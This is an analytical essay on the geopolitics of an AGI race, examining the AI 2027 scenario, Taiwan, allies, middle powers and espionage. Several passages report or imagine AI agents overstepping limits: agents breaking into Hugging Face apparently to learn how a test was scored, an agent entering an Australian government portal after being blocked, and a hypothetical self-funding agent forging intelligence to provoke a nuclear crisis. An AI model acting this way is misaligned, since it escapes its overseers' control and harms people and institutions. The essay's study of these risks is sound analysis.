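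Tan also sets S close to zero, because he expects the first country to reach AGI to end the other's sovereignty. This effectively assumes that the loser has no second-strike capability. If nuclear weapons let the loser keep its territory and government, S is much higher. In the example, the gain from going first falls to 10 when S is 60 and disappears when S is 80. One of Tan's remedies is prize-sharing, an agreement to give the loser part of the winnings. A surviving nuclear force would have a similar effect without an agreement, but it would not protect the loser from a misaligned AI. It also leaves in place the model's more basic warning that knowing the result could be terrible does little to restrain a government that believes its rival will deploy anyway.

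The models therefore differ mainly on whether the rival will deploy in any case. Tan contrasts his paper with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who let players choose before the race begins. They found that both sides can settle on safe development if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. For the scenarios, this suggests that the best chance for a deal comes early, when neither government has much evidence that it needs one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* asks whether the greatest danger lies in this ambiguous period before AGI or in the rapid race itself.

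### A war set off by a third party

These models have two players, and each knows who the other is. Strategists speak of catalytic war when a third party deliberately sets off a war between two nuclear-armed states, or worsens an existing crisis between them, because it expects to gain. In the older literature, the third party is usually a small nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, worries that it could also be an AI agent.

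He imagines an agent that earns money to pay for its own computing and keeps running without human help. Such an agent would be much harder to shut down than a model on one company's servers. It could cause a crisis without access to nuclear systems, for example by paying criminals or a militia to attack people along a disputed border between two nuclear powers, or by sending one government forged messages from the other. It might also pose for years as an amateur analyst of satellite pictures, build a record of accurate reports on one country's missiles, and then publish fabricated evidence during a crisis that the country had moved warheads to a forward base. The other country's intelligence service, which had learned to trust the account, would conclude that it had less warning time and raise its alert level.

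Panda was writing after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They appear to have been trying to understand how a test was scored. The agents were not self-sustaining, since OpenAI paid for their computing and could stop them, so the case is more useful as evidence of how long attribution can take. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A week would be a very long time to wait for that answer in a nuclear crisis. Panda notes that even a government that detects such an agent may believe, under pressure, that its enemy controls it.

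In AI 2027, intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart come close to what Panda describes when they frighten their own militaries into an arms build-up in 2028. The two AIs stop short of war because both expect to do better from a bargain. An independent agent might not want a nuclear war either, since it would destroy the power stations and data centres the agent depends on, but it could still want a crisis. In one of Panda's examples, two nuclear powers are competing to regulate AI, which threatens an agent's computing, so the agent sets them against each other. It would have little more control over the crisis than Kennedy or Khrushchev had over theirs. A joint American and Chinese system for inspecting data centres would threaten such an agent even more directly, so negotiators would have good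 reason to agree first on how each government could check that an alarming message really came from the other.

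## Allies, Taiwan and middle powers

America has treaty allies, bases in their territory and a chip supply that runs through Taiwan, yet other governments hardly act in *AI 2027*. In May 2027 America's allies are "out of the loop". OpenBrain had promised to show Britain's AI Security Institute its models before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outside customers, so it tells the institute nothing about Agent-3, which runs only inside the company. In August the White House gives its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) useful information and limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of conflict. In the Slowdown ending, some European leaders call for their own AI effort in February 2028 but lack the ability to build one, and the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily".

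The August gesture shows that Kokotajlo and colleagues expect America to want allies in a war, but the countries that would matter most in a war over Taiwan are outside the Five Eyes. Japan hosts more American troops than any other foreign country. South Korean firms make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes the chips, but no Taiwanese official appears in the story.

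### Bases and nuclear promises

Extended deterrence is a promise to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The United States has made such promises to Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, but not to Taiwan. It ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. American law provides for selling Taiwan defensive arms, but the United States deliberately leaves open whether it would defend the island.

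The commitments are hard to separate. American aircraft defending Taiwan would probably fly from Japan, and under a 1960 agreement Washington must consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from Japanese bases. If Tokyo agreed, China would have a strong reason to bomb those bases, and an attack on them would involve Japan and its treaty with America. *Legacy or Liability?* (Chivvis, 2025) audits what seven American allies contribute to competition with China. Its criteria include bases, logistics and strike forces for Taiwan, along with help in supplying semiconductors and limiting China's access to advanced technology. By those measures, an ally affects America's position in an AI race whether or not it has a good AI model of its own.

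When both superpowers move forces around Taiwan in February 2027 in the scenario, Japan's government would want to know why it was risking a war. The reason is a stolen AI model that could triple the pace of research. Washington might refuse to say so, but Tokyo would be in an unusually good position to insist on an answer when Washington asked to use the bases. If Japanese ministers learned about Agent-2 in February and told anyone, the public argument about OpenBrain might begin months before the whistleblower goes to the *New York Times* in October. OpenBrain might then have an oversight committee while its models were still weaker than Agent-4. This would change the story more than most additions would, but it depends on Tokyo asking hard questions of an ally it badly needs.

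Allies also worry about whether America would keep its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons, because a president who did so for Seoul might lose Los Angeles. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and still rely on American guarantees, but *Questioning the nuclear umbrella* (2025), a chapter from the EU's security studies institute (EUISS), describes a tentative shift in the debate there. In the 2023 Washington Declaration, America gave South Korea a larger part in nuclear planning, and Seoul reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. *Navigating the new nuclear map*, a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats the declaration as one of several new alliance arrangements. It finds that domestic politics increasingly shapes both the credibility of nuclear guarantees and the pressure to acquire nuclear weapons.

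An American lead in AI could push this debate either way. If AI let America destroy most of an enemy's missiles before launch, its promise to Seoul would be less dangerous to keep and easier to believe. If superintelligence let America win without bases in Asia, Washington would have less reason to make the promise at all. Allies who discovered in October 2027 that Washington had been showing them obsolete models would probably suspect that it needed them less, and some might start nuclear programmes. None could finish one before the Oversight Committee votes, but China's military planners would have to consider a nuclear-armed Japan or South Korea within a few years, which would give them another reason to act early.

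### Balancing against the leader

In January 2025 Dario Amodei argued for tight controls on chip exports to China. Without millions of chips, he wrote, China would fall behind, and "we'll (at least temporarily) live in a unipolar world", meaning one in which a single state is far stronger than the rest. He was unsure whether that would last, but hoped America could turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

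International relations scholars disagree sharply about whether such a world is safe. Many realists expect weaker states to balance against the strongest by arming or forming coalitions. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with a single power or several, partly because two can watch each other closely. Power transition theorists see the most danger when a rising state catches up with the leader, as Germany did with Britain before 1914. On their view, an American lead of several years would be fairly safe, and the most dangerous situation would resemble autumn 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind.

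The evidence from the 1990s is inconclusive. After the Soviet collapse, America was stronger than any state had been in modern times, and no serious coalition formed against it. But it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, and other governments brought the Kyoto climate protocol into force without American ratification. Stephen Walt explains the lack of a coalition by arguing that states balance against threats more than against power. Most governments did not think America would invade them. Even a friendly government might see America as a threat if it believed America was about to get an uncontrolled superintelligence.

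Two episodes show how allies have responded when a partner withheld a decisive technology. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets although British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain decided to build its own and tested it in October 1952, and America resumed full cooperation in 1958. In 1959 Moscow broke its promise to give China a prototype atomic bomb. China continued alone, and within a decade Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border. Both allies eventually built the weapon, but each needed at least five years after being cut off.

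The governments that call for a pause at the October summits in *AI 2027* are the beginning of a balancing coalition. Several are, unusually, American partners, and together they would frighten Washington more than any of them would alone. Realistically, the summits would produce threats, such as barring OpenBrain from European markets or refusing to service chip-making machines, and the committee would have to weigh these alongside DeepCent's progress. The threats might persuade two members to support a pause, or convince the others that America must finish before the coalition becomes effective.

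### A war that comes first

In mid-2026, Chinese officials in the story discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. In August 2027 the island still supplies more than 80 per cent of American AI chips, so hawks in Beijing want action against it. By December, in the Slowdown ending, China has been "prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". None of this leads to action in the story, and the reader never learns what happens to Taiwan.

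China has wanted Taiwan since 1949, for reasons unrelated to AI. It is building barges that can land vehicles on a beach, and it holds exercises around the island that could turn into a blockade. Xi Jinping is 73 and may want unification as his legacy. American officials have said that he told his army to be ready by its centenary in 2027, which does not mean he has decided to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

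How much weight scenarios should give to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before AGI depends on when AGI arrives. Early in 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of an invasion at 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. Both figures imply a risk of about 11 or 12 per cent a year. If AGI arrives in 2027, it will probably precede an invasion. If it arrives in the 2030s, as some *AI 2027* forecasters now think quite possible, the same annual risk would make an invasion before AGI about as likely as not.

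In March 2026, American intelligence agencies assessed that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. That is better evidence about 2027 than a prediction market with few expert traders, and it suggests that the market's numbers are too high. At 3 per cent a year, the chance would be about 6 per cent by the end of 2027 and 11 per cent by 2030. But the assessment covers only a planned invasion in 2027, and doesn't rule out a blockade, an accidental war or a change of plan. In the story, China's leaders do not fully grasp what AI means for their security until August 2027, so an assessment made seventeen months earlier could be right about their plans and still fail to predict their actions.

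*AI 2027* therefore falls short mainly because it has no branch in which Taiwan is invaded, and less because it doesn't predict an invasion. It devotes several appendices to uncertainty about AI but only a few sentences to a war that could delay its whole timeline. A scenario with one storyline can reasonably leave out an event with a 10 per cent chance, but the omission is harder to defend in forecasts that extend into the 2030s.

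### What losing the chips would change

The scenario gives enough figures to estimate roughly how a war would affect AI compute. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute, and American companies together, including OpenBrain, have 70 per cent. China has 10 per cent, almost all of it used by DeepCent, and the remaining 20 per cent is elsewhere. In a normal year in the story, everyone's compute roughly doubles.

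Suppose that Taiwan's factories stop at the end of August. America then loses 80 per cent of its new chips, and assume that the rest of the world does too. China also depends on Taiwan. A footnote on the year to mid-2026 divides its new compute into smuggled Nvidia chips (equivalent to 450,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip), Chinese-made Huawei chips (800,000) and legal imports (250,000). The smuggled and imported chips come mostly from Taiwan. If only the Huawei share survives, China keeps about 53 per cent of its normal additions. Taking the world's compute in August 2027 as 100, the position a year later would be:

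| | August 2027 | August 2028 with Taiwan | August 2028 without Taiwan | Share without Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20 | 40 | 24 | 19% |
| All American companies | 70 | 140 | 84 | 68% |
| China (mostly DeepCent) | 10 | 20 | 15 | 12% |
| World | 100 | 200 | 123 | 100% |

Shares of compute barely change. The world has nearly 40 per cent less compute than it otherwise would, but America keeps most of its advantage because it already owns the chips. OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent falls from 2:1 to about 1.6:1. Even if China could make all its new chips at home, the lead would still be 1.2:1. Over three months, the change is too small to matter.

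The estimate is rough and probably overstates America's losses in one respect, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes these chips, also has a plant in Arizona, though in 2025 that plant was still sending its wafers to Taiwan for packaging. I have also ignored the possibility that China captures the factories intact. To run them, it would need their engineers and foreign machines and parts, and either side might destroy the plants first. A blockade without a war could be better for Beijing, because Washington might loosen its export controls to end it, especially if the President didn't yet understand what the chips were for.

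How much the loss of Taiwan slows research depends heavily on when it happens. Compute accounts for about half of AI progress in the story, so if m is the multiplier on algorithmic progress and g is the growth of compute relative to normal, the overall pace is (m + g)/2. Losing Taiwan cuts g from 1 to 0.2. In early 2026, when m is 1.5, the pace falls from 1.25 to 0.85, about a third. In August 2027, when m is 25, it falls from 13 to 12.6, or 3 per cent. The real loss would be larger, because OpenBrain needs compute to run experiments and the shortage would hurt it more over time. Still, a war in 2026 would clearly delay the story, whereas one in the autumn of 2027 would hardly slow OpenBrain before the committee votes.

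A Taiwan war would change the politics much more. Without a supply of new chips, the government would probably carry out its plan to transfer rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain immediately, since that needs no new chips. In theory, this would give the committee a large enough lead to pause without losing it, but a cabinet at war with China would probably disagree. My guess is that a Taiwan war in 2027 makes the Race ending more likely, even though it removes some of the technical reasons for racing.

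A later war would do the most damage to the Slowdown ending. The treaty of July 2028 depends on both countries replacing their chips, over several months, with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. With Taiwan's factories destroyed, America would have to replace most of its stock while producing chips at a fifth of its normal rate. Robot-built factories might make up the difference by then, but otherwise the treaty would take years to enforce, and either side could cheat in the meantime.

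### What middle powers can stop

A middle power is a state that cannot lead the AI race but can affect it through chips, alliances or weapons. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (December 2025), from the AI-safety company Conjecture, examines such states on the assumption that AI comes to automate AI research and governments fail to agree on limits. In its scenario, access to the best AI then overwhelmingly determines what each state can do, and the leader's advantage can only grow. Middle powers cannot compete, and none of them can force a superpower to stop by acting alone.

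The executive summary, which Climateer Investing (2025) reprinted, considers two exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding chips or equipment, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Some middle powers have large nuclear arsenals and could threaten to use them to stop AI research. However, nobody could say exactly which training run would trigger an attack, and the only punishment would be nuclear war, with no smaller step to take first. France, for example, could hardly expect anyone to believe that it would accept its own destruction to stop work at a data centre in Texas.

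A middle power could ally itself with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy Conjecture calls the Vassal's Wager. Most of America's allies in *AI 2027* are in this position without having chosen it. The strategy succeeds only if the superpower reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty, which nothing would compel it to do. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the strategy would succeed about 24 per cent of the time (0.7^4).

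The "handful of years" is a weak point in the argument about chips. Seventeen months pass between the theft of Agent-2 and the treaty in the Slowdown ending, so an embargo could outlast the entire race. In a short race, the superpowers are protected by their existing stock of chips, as the calculation for Taiwan shows. The embargoes would also work at different speeds. Korean memory goes into every new AI chip, so stopping it would be felt within months. ASML's machines would keep printing chips long after the company stopped selling them, though they need spare parts. These countries have the most leverage before an intelligence explosion, when new compute still drives progress and a threat to withhold it might get them included in negotiations, but that is also when their governments have the least reason to risk a quarrel with Washington.

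Conjecture's follow-up, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, recommends a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence, which would not need the superpowers' cooperation at first. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives more general advice for resisting coercion by great powers: be hard to conquer, join with others and make something they cannot do without. Conjecture is most pessimistic about the last of these, but others are less so. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* points to factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which become more valuable as AI improves, and to a second-strike capability, which a state would keep for bargaining. It also suggests that America could put data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space, to lock in a deal. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, wants allied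 democracies to build their own frontier models, which Reed says would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a third of the $400 billion that companies in *AI 2027* spend annually on data centres by early 2026. Forethought advises against trying, because it thinks catching up with America would be very hard.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power* casts doubt on whether middle powers can control their own AI if the best models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital. Chatham House describes an alternative in which a state commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. This amounts to making the Vassal's Wager deliberately, but the government at least has something to bargain over before it commits.

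### An ally told late

In mid-June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting figures on Australia's public spending on medicines. When an official site blocked its access to some data, it entered an old portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health scheme Medicare, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The government believes the agent saw no personal data. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general address that officials checked once a day. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before that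 email.

Australia, a Five Eyes member and one of America's closest military partners, waited a month to hear about an intrusion into its own systems. A company had handled the incident as an ordinary software flaw, so the delay did not require anyone in Washington to decide to hide it. *AI 2027* attributes the secrecy mainly to choices by OpenBrain and the White House, but the Australian case suggests that neglect could leave allies just as uninformed.

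In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the intrusion should not have happened and that the company's first responses "fell short", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon said that OpenAI now watched its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. It plans a regulator that can test models and fine companies, mandatory reporting of incidents within a set time, and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI from breaking the law. OpenAI will probably face no penalty, and the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information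 Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries inside the government too.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable but the hack minor, and his government has directed its anger at the company, not at the alliance with America. An ally that learned of a hidden AGI would have a far larger grievance, so this mild response is weak evidence of how allies would react in October 2027. The timing of the response is more useful evidence. Australia moved quickly for a democratic government, yet it took two months to accept the recommendations, and legislation is to follow in early 2027. In the story, the memo leaks and the committee votes within the same month. At its August speed, OpenBrain would make about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress in the thirty days that Canberra waited.

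The best case for leaving allies out is that, if the decisive part of the race lasts from August to December 2027, no ally can pass a law, build a model or make a bomb in time, and a chip embargo would have little effect. The argument is strong for those months, but it assumes that the allies have prepared nothing before August. Within days, Tokyo could refuse the use of a base, Seoul could halt a shipment of memory, and The Hague could stop engineers from going to service a machine. Such threats would worry officials before they affected anyone's compute, and only two votes need to change in October. To make them in time, an allied government would have to know by the spring of 2027 what OpenBrain was running, and in *AI 2027* China's spies know far more about that than America's allies do.

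## Spies, estimates and what each side knows

Intelligence services play a larger part in *AI 2027* than any other branch of government. Chinese agents work inside OpenBrain for years, steal its best model and pass its methods to Beijing. American counter-intelligence officers vet the staff, tap their phones and catch the last spy in August 2027. Without the theft of Agent-2, DeepCent would probably still trail OpenBrain by about six months in October, and the Oversight Committee would have much less reason to keep using Agent-4.

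### The theft of Agent-2

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's writers, estimates how well each side protects its secrets. It adapts the scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which grades defences from 1 to 5 by the strongest attacker they should stop. In Dean's version, a company reaches a level when it has a 95 per cent chance of holding off the corresponding attacker for two months.

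| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | OpenBrain reaches it by | DeepCent reaches it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| 2 | Professional hackers | $10,000 | December 2024 | December 2026 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders | $1 million | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by state agencies | $10 million | August 2027 | April 2027 |
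| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | $1 billion | December 2027 | December 2027 |

Chinese intelligence belongs in the last two rows, so OpenBrain's defences in early 2027 are not built to stop it. Dean estimates that about 2,000 employees can see OpenBrain's most valuable research ideas at the end of 2026, and that 20 of them leak to China. He bases his starting rate of half a per cent on the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. By January 2027 only about 200 employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, but several people in the project work for China, often because they have families there.

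In February an insider with an administrator's login lets the attackers into 25 servers running Agent-2, perhaps without knowing what they want the login for. The servers encrypt the weights, but the login gives access to the key. The attackers copy four per cent of the file, about 100 gigabytes, from each server. Each piece leaves the data centre in under five minutes, and all 2.5 terabytes are out within two hours of the first break-in. Even if all 25 servers sent their pieces at once, they would need only about 8 per cent of the site's outgoing capacity. The attackers could therefore plausibly hide the transfer if they could also fool or disable the monitoring.

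The theft is detected when a monitoring program built on Agent-1 notices something odd early one morning. The company tells the White House, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". This is a favourable assumption about American detection. Ten people at a security workshop in January 2025 gave Washington only a 47 per cent chance of learning about such a theft within a month. Dean reasonably adjusted this upwards because officials in the scenario are already watching AI closely. But signs of a state operation don't identify the state, and Russia is trying to steal the same model at the time. Before authorising an attack, a real president would probably hear that China was the most likely culprit, with a stated level of confidence.

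If nobody had noticed China's theft of Agent-2 until the summer, America would not have launched cyberattacks in February, and China would not have moved forces around Taiwan in response. OpenBrain's security would also have seemed less urgent, so China could have stolen Agent-3 too. In October the committee might have believed that America was six months ahead, when the real gap was much smaller, and stopped using Agent-4 because a pause seemed to carry little risk. The mistake would have led Washington to choose the safer option, but China would still be running a model that might be just as misaligned.

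Once OpenBrain knows about the theft, soldiers and intelligence officers join its security team and close most of the fast connections out of its data centres. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, so copying it would now take more than three months. Everyone who works on the models must obtain a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and AI safety sympathisers, who might become whistleblowers. The measures are believable, but sidelining or firing these people leaves fewer staff to question the evidence about Agent-4 when the committee needs them in October. Despite the measures, one spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps sending research secrets until August.

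### What spies usually take

Separately from his case against AGI, Lindsay argues that people who discuss cyber threats exaggerate catastrophic warfare and neglect espionage, which is more common and more mundane. He blames incentives in industry and government to overstate what advanced technology can do. He also expects AI to make intelligence and covert action more complicated, whereas the scenarios tend to make them more decisive. For most of 2027, the story fits his view better than one might expect, since espionage erases much of America's lead while the American cyberattacks in February achieve little.

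The public record since 2025 is also mostly about espionage. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in 2022 and 2023 while pursuing business plans in China. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said they did this for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a security vendor, repeats CrowdStrike's claim that five China-linked hacking groups are attacking AI and technology firms, but says it could not verify this independently.

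These cases involve designs, methods and a model's answers. There is no confirmed public case of a government stealing the weights of a leading American model. Victims often keep thefts secret, so this isn't strong evidence that none has happened. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants thought that a state would probably steal such weights before 2030. But ideas are much easier to steal than weights. Dean compares a kilobyte of research secrets a month with two terabytes of weights, and says the secrets need about a million times less bandwidth. His own figures make it two billion times less, and a researcher could memorize a kilobyte.

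If DeepCent relied mainly on leaks and distillation, it would still catch up to some extent, but there would be no single theft to detect. Washington would have less reason to retaliate in February, and neither side would have an obvious moment to move forces around Taiwan. DeepCent might also stay further behind, since it would have to train its own models with about half of OpenBrain's compute. The scenario's one big theft is possible, but gradual leaks are closer to what has happened so far.

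### Who knows that China is two months behind

The narrator of *AI 2027* knows exactly how the race stands in August 2027, including DeepCent's two-month lag and the research multipliers of 10 and 25. OpenBrain's leaders use the two-month figure in September, and those who want to keep Agent-4 running use it again before the committee in October, but nobody disputes it or asks where it came from.

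Given Dean's estimates, it is hard to see who could have told them. He estimates that America has ten sources inside the Chinese project at the end of 2025, three a year later, one in April 2027 and none after May. By then DeepCent's main site has no outside connections, and American hackers have already failed to break into it. China loses its last spy in August. So by the time of the committee's vote, each side would be guessing about the other's newest models.

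The phrase "two months behind" is also ambiguous. It could mean that DeepCent's models are as good as OpenBrain's were two months ago, or that DeepCent needs two months to reach OpenBrain's present position. If OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, it does roughly 35 months of ordinary algorithmic work in those two months. DeepCent, at a multiplier of 10, would need about three and a half months to do the same work. Officials might vote differently depending on which figure they heard.

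A national intelligence estimate, in which American agencies state their joint judgement and record their disagreements, would at least expose this confusion, but the story never mentions one. Intelligence services collect information, analyse it, warn leaders, and try to deceive their opponents. They also carry out covert action, which changes events abroad while hiding the government's role. Mistakes can happen at each stage, and the best-documented American example concerns missiles.

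### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, and many Americans concluded that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958 American analysts thought that Moscow could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The declassified estimates show how the numbers for 1961 changed:

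| Estimate made | By | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 |
| Later | Historians | 4, or about 6 with the test range |

The first failure was in collecting intelligence. American U-2 spy planes flew over only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower limited the flights because they risked a confrontation. Photographs that showed no missiles did not prove that there were none elsewhere. Analysts filled the gap by estimating how many missiles Soviet industry could build, rather than how many it was building. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, which was still about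 ten times too high.

Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, but he did not want to prove it by revealing the U-2 flights. Satellite photographs from the new Corona programme settled the question in 1961. The early Soviet missile was so big that it needed a railway and a large launch pad, which were hard to hide from overhead cameras.

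By then, overestimates of Soviet strength had already helped persuade the Kennedy administration to speed up its missile programmes, and it eventually built 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that America was well ahead. Some historians think this exposure of Khrushchev's bluff was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

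An estimate of DeepCent's progress could go wrong in similar ways. With no sources at the site, analysts would ask what OpenBrain could have done with a stolen Agent-2 and half the chips, and assume that DeepCent had done about as well. Like the Air Force in 1960, OpenBrain's executives would have a motive to exaggerate their rival's strength, because a close race is their best argument against stopping. In the story, the two-month figure comes to the committee from people who want to continue. If it were wrong by only a factor of two, the true gap could be anywhere from one month to four. A pause would give away a one-month lead almost at once, but a four-month lead would give the safety team time to investigate Agent-4, and America might still be ahead afterwards.

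AI would speed up intelligence collection but introduce errors of its own. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. An analyst who received thousands of such reports every day could make a worse estimate despite having more information.

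Warning can fail even when the information is good. In 1973 Israeli intelligence had detailed reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israeli airfields, so they dismissed the reports until hours before the attack. *AI 2027* handles this problem fairly well. In May 2027 the President's advisers agree that AGI is close, but superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to most officials, who don't believe what is happening until August. The story lacks a dissenting official who gives the warning in February, and a record showing that somebody ignored him.

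Deception would be harder for the committee to handle. In October Beijing wants America to pause, and the committee would find pausing easier if China looked far behind. DeepCent could create that impression by releasing weak models and leaking pessimistic memos. But Beijing also wants a treaty, and Washington has more reason to negotiate with a close rival. Chinese leaders would have to choose which impression to give, whereas Khrushchev only had to look strong. American analysts, who know about both motives, would struggle to interpret even an accurate leak.

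Covert action makes the estimates even less accurate. Dean expects each side to begin with hidden sabotage, because a bug that stays in place can disrupt the other's research for weeks or months. He estimates that sabotage slows DeepCent by 10 per cent in August 2027 and 40 per cent in December. An American official would need to know how fast DeepCent would have gone without the sabotage, which nobody in Washington can observe. The saboteurs would probably report success, since they had broken in and no evidence contradicted them.

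### What a satellite can count

Defenders of the scenario can reply that data centres are much easier to find than a few missiles. In the story, American diplomats planning for an arms control treaty note that large data centres are "hard to miss". The zone at Tianwan draws 2 gigawatts in February 2027 and 4 in August, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines would appear in satellite photographs. Chips also leave a trail of purchases and shipments, though smugglers would try to hide it.

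The photographs would give a useful estimate of China's compute. At the scenario's ratio of power to chips, 4 gigawatts implies the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. If the site used less efficient chips that needed twice the power for the same work, the true figure would be about 2.5 million. An error of a factor of two is much smaller than the errors of 1960, so Kokotajlo and colleagues can reasonably assume that both governments know roughly how many chips each side has.

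Research speed would be harder to observe. Dean projects that DeepCent's research multiplier will rise from 1.5 in December 2026 to 10 in August 2027, mostly because of better models, beginning with the stolen one. From above, the zone would look only like a site that had doubled its power supply. Another 15 per cent of China's compute works for DeepCent outside the zone. In October 2027, American analysts might honestly report high confidence that DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute, but low confidence that it is between one and five months behind. The compute estimate helps the members who want to stop, because a rival with half the compute would find it hard to pull far ahead during a short pause.

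### Whether Beijing has woken up

Estimating what a rival intends is even harder. *AI 2027* has China waking up to the importance of AGI in mid-2026, an estimate readers can already check.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine items about the scenario, most from the first few days after its publication in April 2025. Many left out China, DeepCent or the race. An article on two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, printed a timeline with every reference to China removed. Most items had few readers, but a discussion on the question site Zhihu drew about 155,000 views, and many people there complained of anti-Chinese bias. The scenario's website remained accessible in China without special software, even though one of its endings includes the fall of the Communist Party.

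The study suggests using censorship as an indicator. If Beijing came to see AGI as critical to national security, it might consistently block foreign forecasts, tighten control of domestic discussion and issue an official line on AGI. The study found no clear sign of any of this, and called the evidence on whether Beijing had recognized AGI's importance ambiguous. The method is clever but weak, because Chinese writers often censor themselves to protect their accounts, and those cuts are better evidence of what bloggers fear than of what the leadership believes. Censors might also have ignored the website because hardly anyone was reading it.

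Official Chinese policy up to 2026 points towards spreading AI widely. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the government's "AI Plus" initiative as an umbrella strategy for putting AI into the economy, government, research and daily life, rather than a single project. The State Council's 2025 plan covers six fields, including science and industry. It includes automated research and development, so it doesn't rule out work like OpenBrain's, but a government that wanted one national AGI project would be unlikely to start by promoting AI use so broadly. The China specialists in Webster's survey of the AI debate read Chinese policy similarly.

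In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in an official magazine, *China Cyberspace*. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called it one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses the dangers. Chen's main worry was that "hostile forces" would use fake images, generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. He also warned that AI would help foreign intelligence services gather state and commercial secrets, and that leading countries would use national security as an excuse to restrict technology. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) stressed his call for a comprehensive system to control the risks so that AI could develop in an orderly way.

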